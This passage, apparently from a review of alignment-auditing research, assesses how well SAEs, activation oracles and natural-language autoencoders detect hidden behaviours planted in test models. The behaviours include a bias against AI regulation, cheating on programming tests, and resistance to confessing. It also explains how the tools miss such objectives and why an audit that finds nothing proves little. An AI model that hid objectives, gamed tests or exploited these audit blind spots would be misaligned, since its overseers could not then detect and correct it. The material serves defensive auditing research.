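SAEs and the logit lens, which reads likely next words from a middle layer, gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles did better, beating ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the easiest setting. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that use a model's internals lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average. A poor lead therefore makes an audit less likely to succeed. For example, steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the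 investigator wasted effort investigating them.

The SAE tool relied heavily on labels. It collected the 50 strongest features at each token of 50 generic prompts, and a language model discarded the tokens where the features didn't share a theme. This filtering would tend to hide a good feature that has a bad label. The tool would also miss a behaviour that doesn't affect the features on generic prompts.

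SAEs clearly helped in one case. In one of the models biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and 8 of 16 with them. Features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. For a single model, chance alone would produce a gain this large less than 1% of the time, but one such gain among 56 models wouldn't be very surprising. Luck is less likely here because the labels led the investigator to the right questions. Even so, the prompting tools that succeeded in 15 of 16 runs would have been a better choice.

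In another model, which cheated on programming tests, one feature was labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same labels, so *AuditBench* may understate their value.

A stronger model can also make the interpretability tool unnecessary. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a book's date of writing, or a writer's age or native language, better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. An outside auditor should try simple alternatives like this before crediting a tool with finding something hidden.

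### Do the descriptions hold in other languages?

None of these studies tests whether an NLA or an oracle describes the same conversation equally well in two languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated NLA descriptions into French and found that the reconstructor still worked nearly as well, but they did not change the language of the text that the model had read. Karvonen and colleagues asked oracles to identify a text's language, which is much easier than describing its content. The native-language task used essays in English. *AuditBench* reports results by behaviour and training method, and none of its behaviours depends on the language of the conversation.

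NLAs could be more reliable across languages than single SAE features. The verbaliser starts as a full copy of the language model, so it may be able to use whatever the model has learned about Serbian, and it doesn't depend on one feature passing a threshold. But it was trained to write descriptions using English summaries, and a fluent English description of activations on Serbian text would look equally convincing if it were wrong.

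A direct test could use the conversation in which the tool returns 492 instead of 491, translated by a person into several languages. The arithmetic would stay the same, and researchers could check whether the NLA still mentioned the earlier answer. For evaluation awareness, they would also need ordinary conversations in each language to measure how often the NLA reports suspicion where there is none. The 1% figure for Claude's website doesn't give that rate for Serbian unless someone separates the results by language.

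### What would an auditor need before relying on these tools?

Most researchers on both sides agree that a label or description can suggest a hypothesis. They disagree more about whether anyone can then confirm the hypothesis. Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to check NLA findings by other means is sound "exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can check a claim about rhymes, but a released model with a hidden aim wouldn't come with a record of that aim. Their argument is mostly right about motives, but a motive usually has consequences that an auditor can look for. The wrong-language case involved a real model with no planted answer, and the description still led to training data that anyone with access could inspect.

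A safety case (a written argument that a system is safe enough to use) could therefore cite a feature or description to support a specific finding. It should name the observation that would have counted against the finding, such as the absence of the faulty training data. An outside auditor would also want to know how many features or descriptions the developer looked at, because a search through thousands will turn up some that seem meaningful. The auditor would need the saved labels, the layer and some account of the text used to train the tool. Access to the model would be better still, because the auditor could then repeat the check.

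It is much harder to justify citing silence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and a tool would find it with probability $s$ and never raises a false alarm. If an audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,(1 - s)}{0.1\,(1 - s) + 0.9}.$$

With the NLA's best result, $s = 0.15$, this is 8.6%, so the audit has changed it very little. Twenty audits that found nothing would lower it to about 0.4% if their chances of success were independent. They wouldn't be independent if the tool was applied at the wrong layer or its SAE had no feature for the objective, because all twenty would then fail for the same reason.

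When Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for longer, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a maths answer. They suggest that the NLA may drop information that contributes little to reconstruction. Descriptions may also miss information because the activation doesn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some of what it represents into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

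Before treating a tool's failure to find a problem as evidence that there is none, an auditor should therefore ask how often the tool found similar problems planted in similar models. The planted problems should include some that appear only in the languages the safety case covers. One type of test model isn't enough, because average success across the tools in *AuditBench* ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type to 22.2% on the hardest, and nobody knows which type a real misaligned model would resemble.
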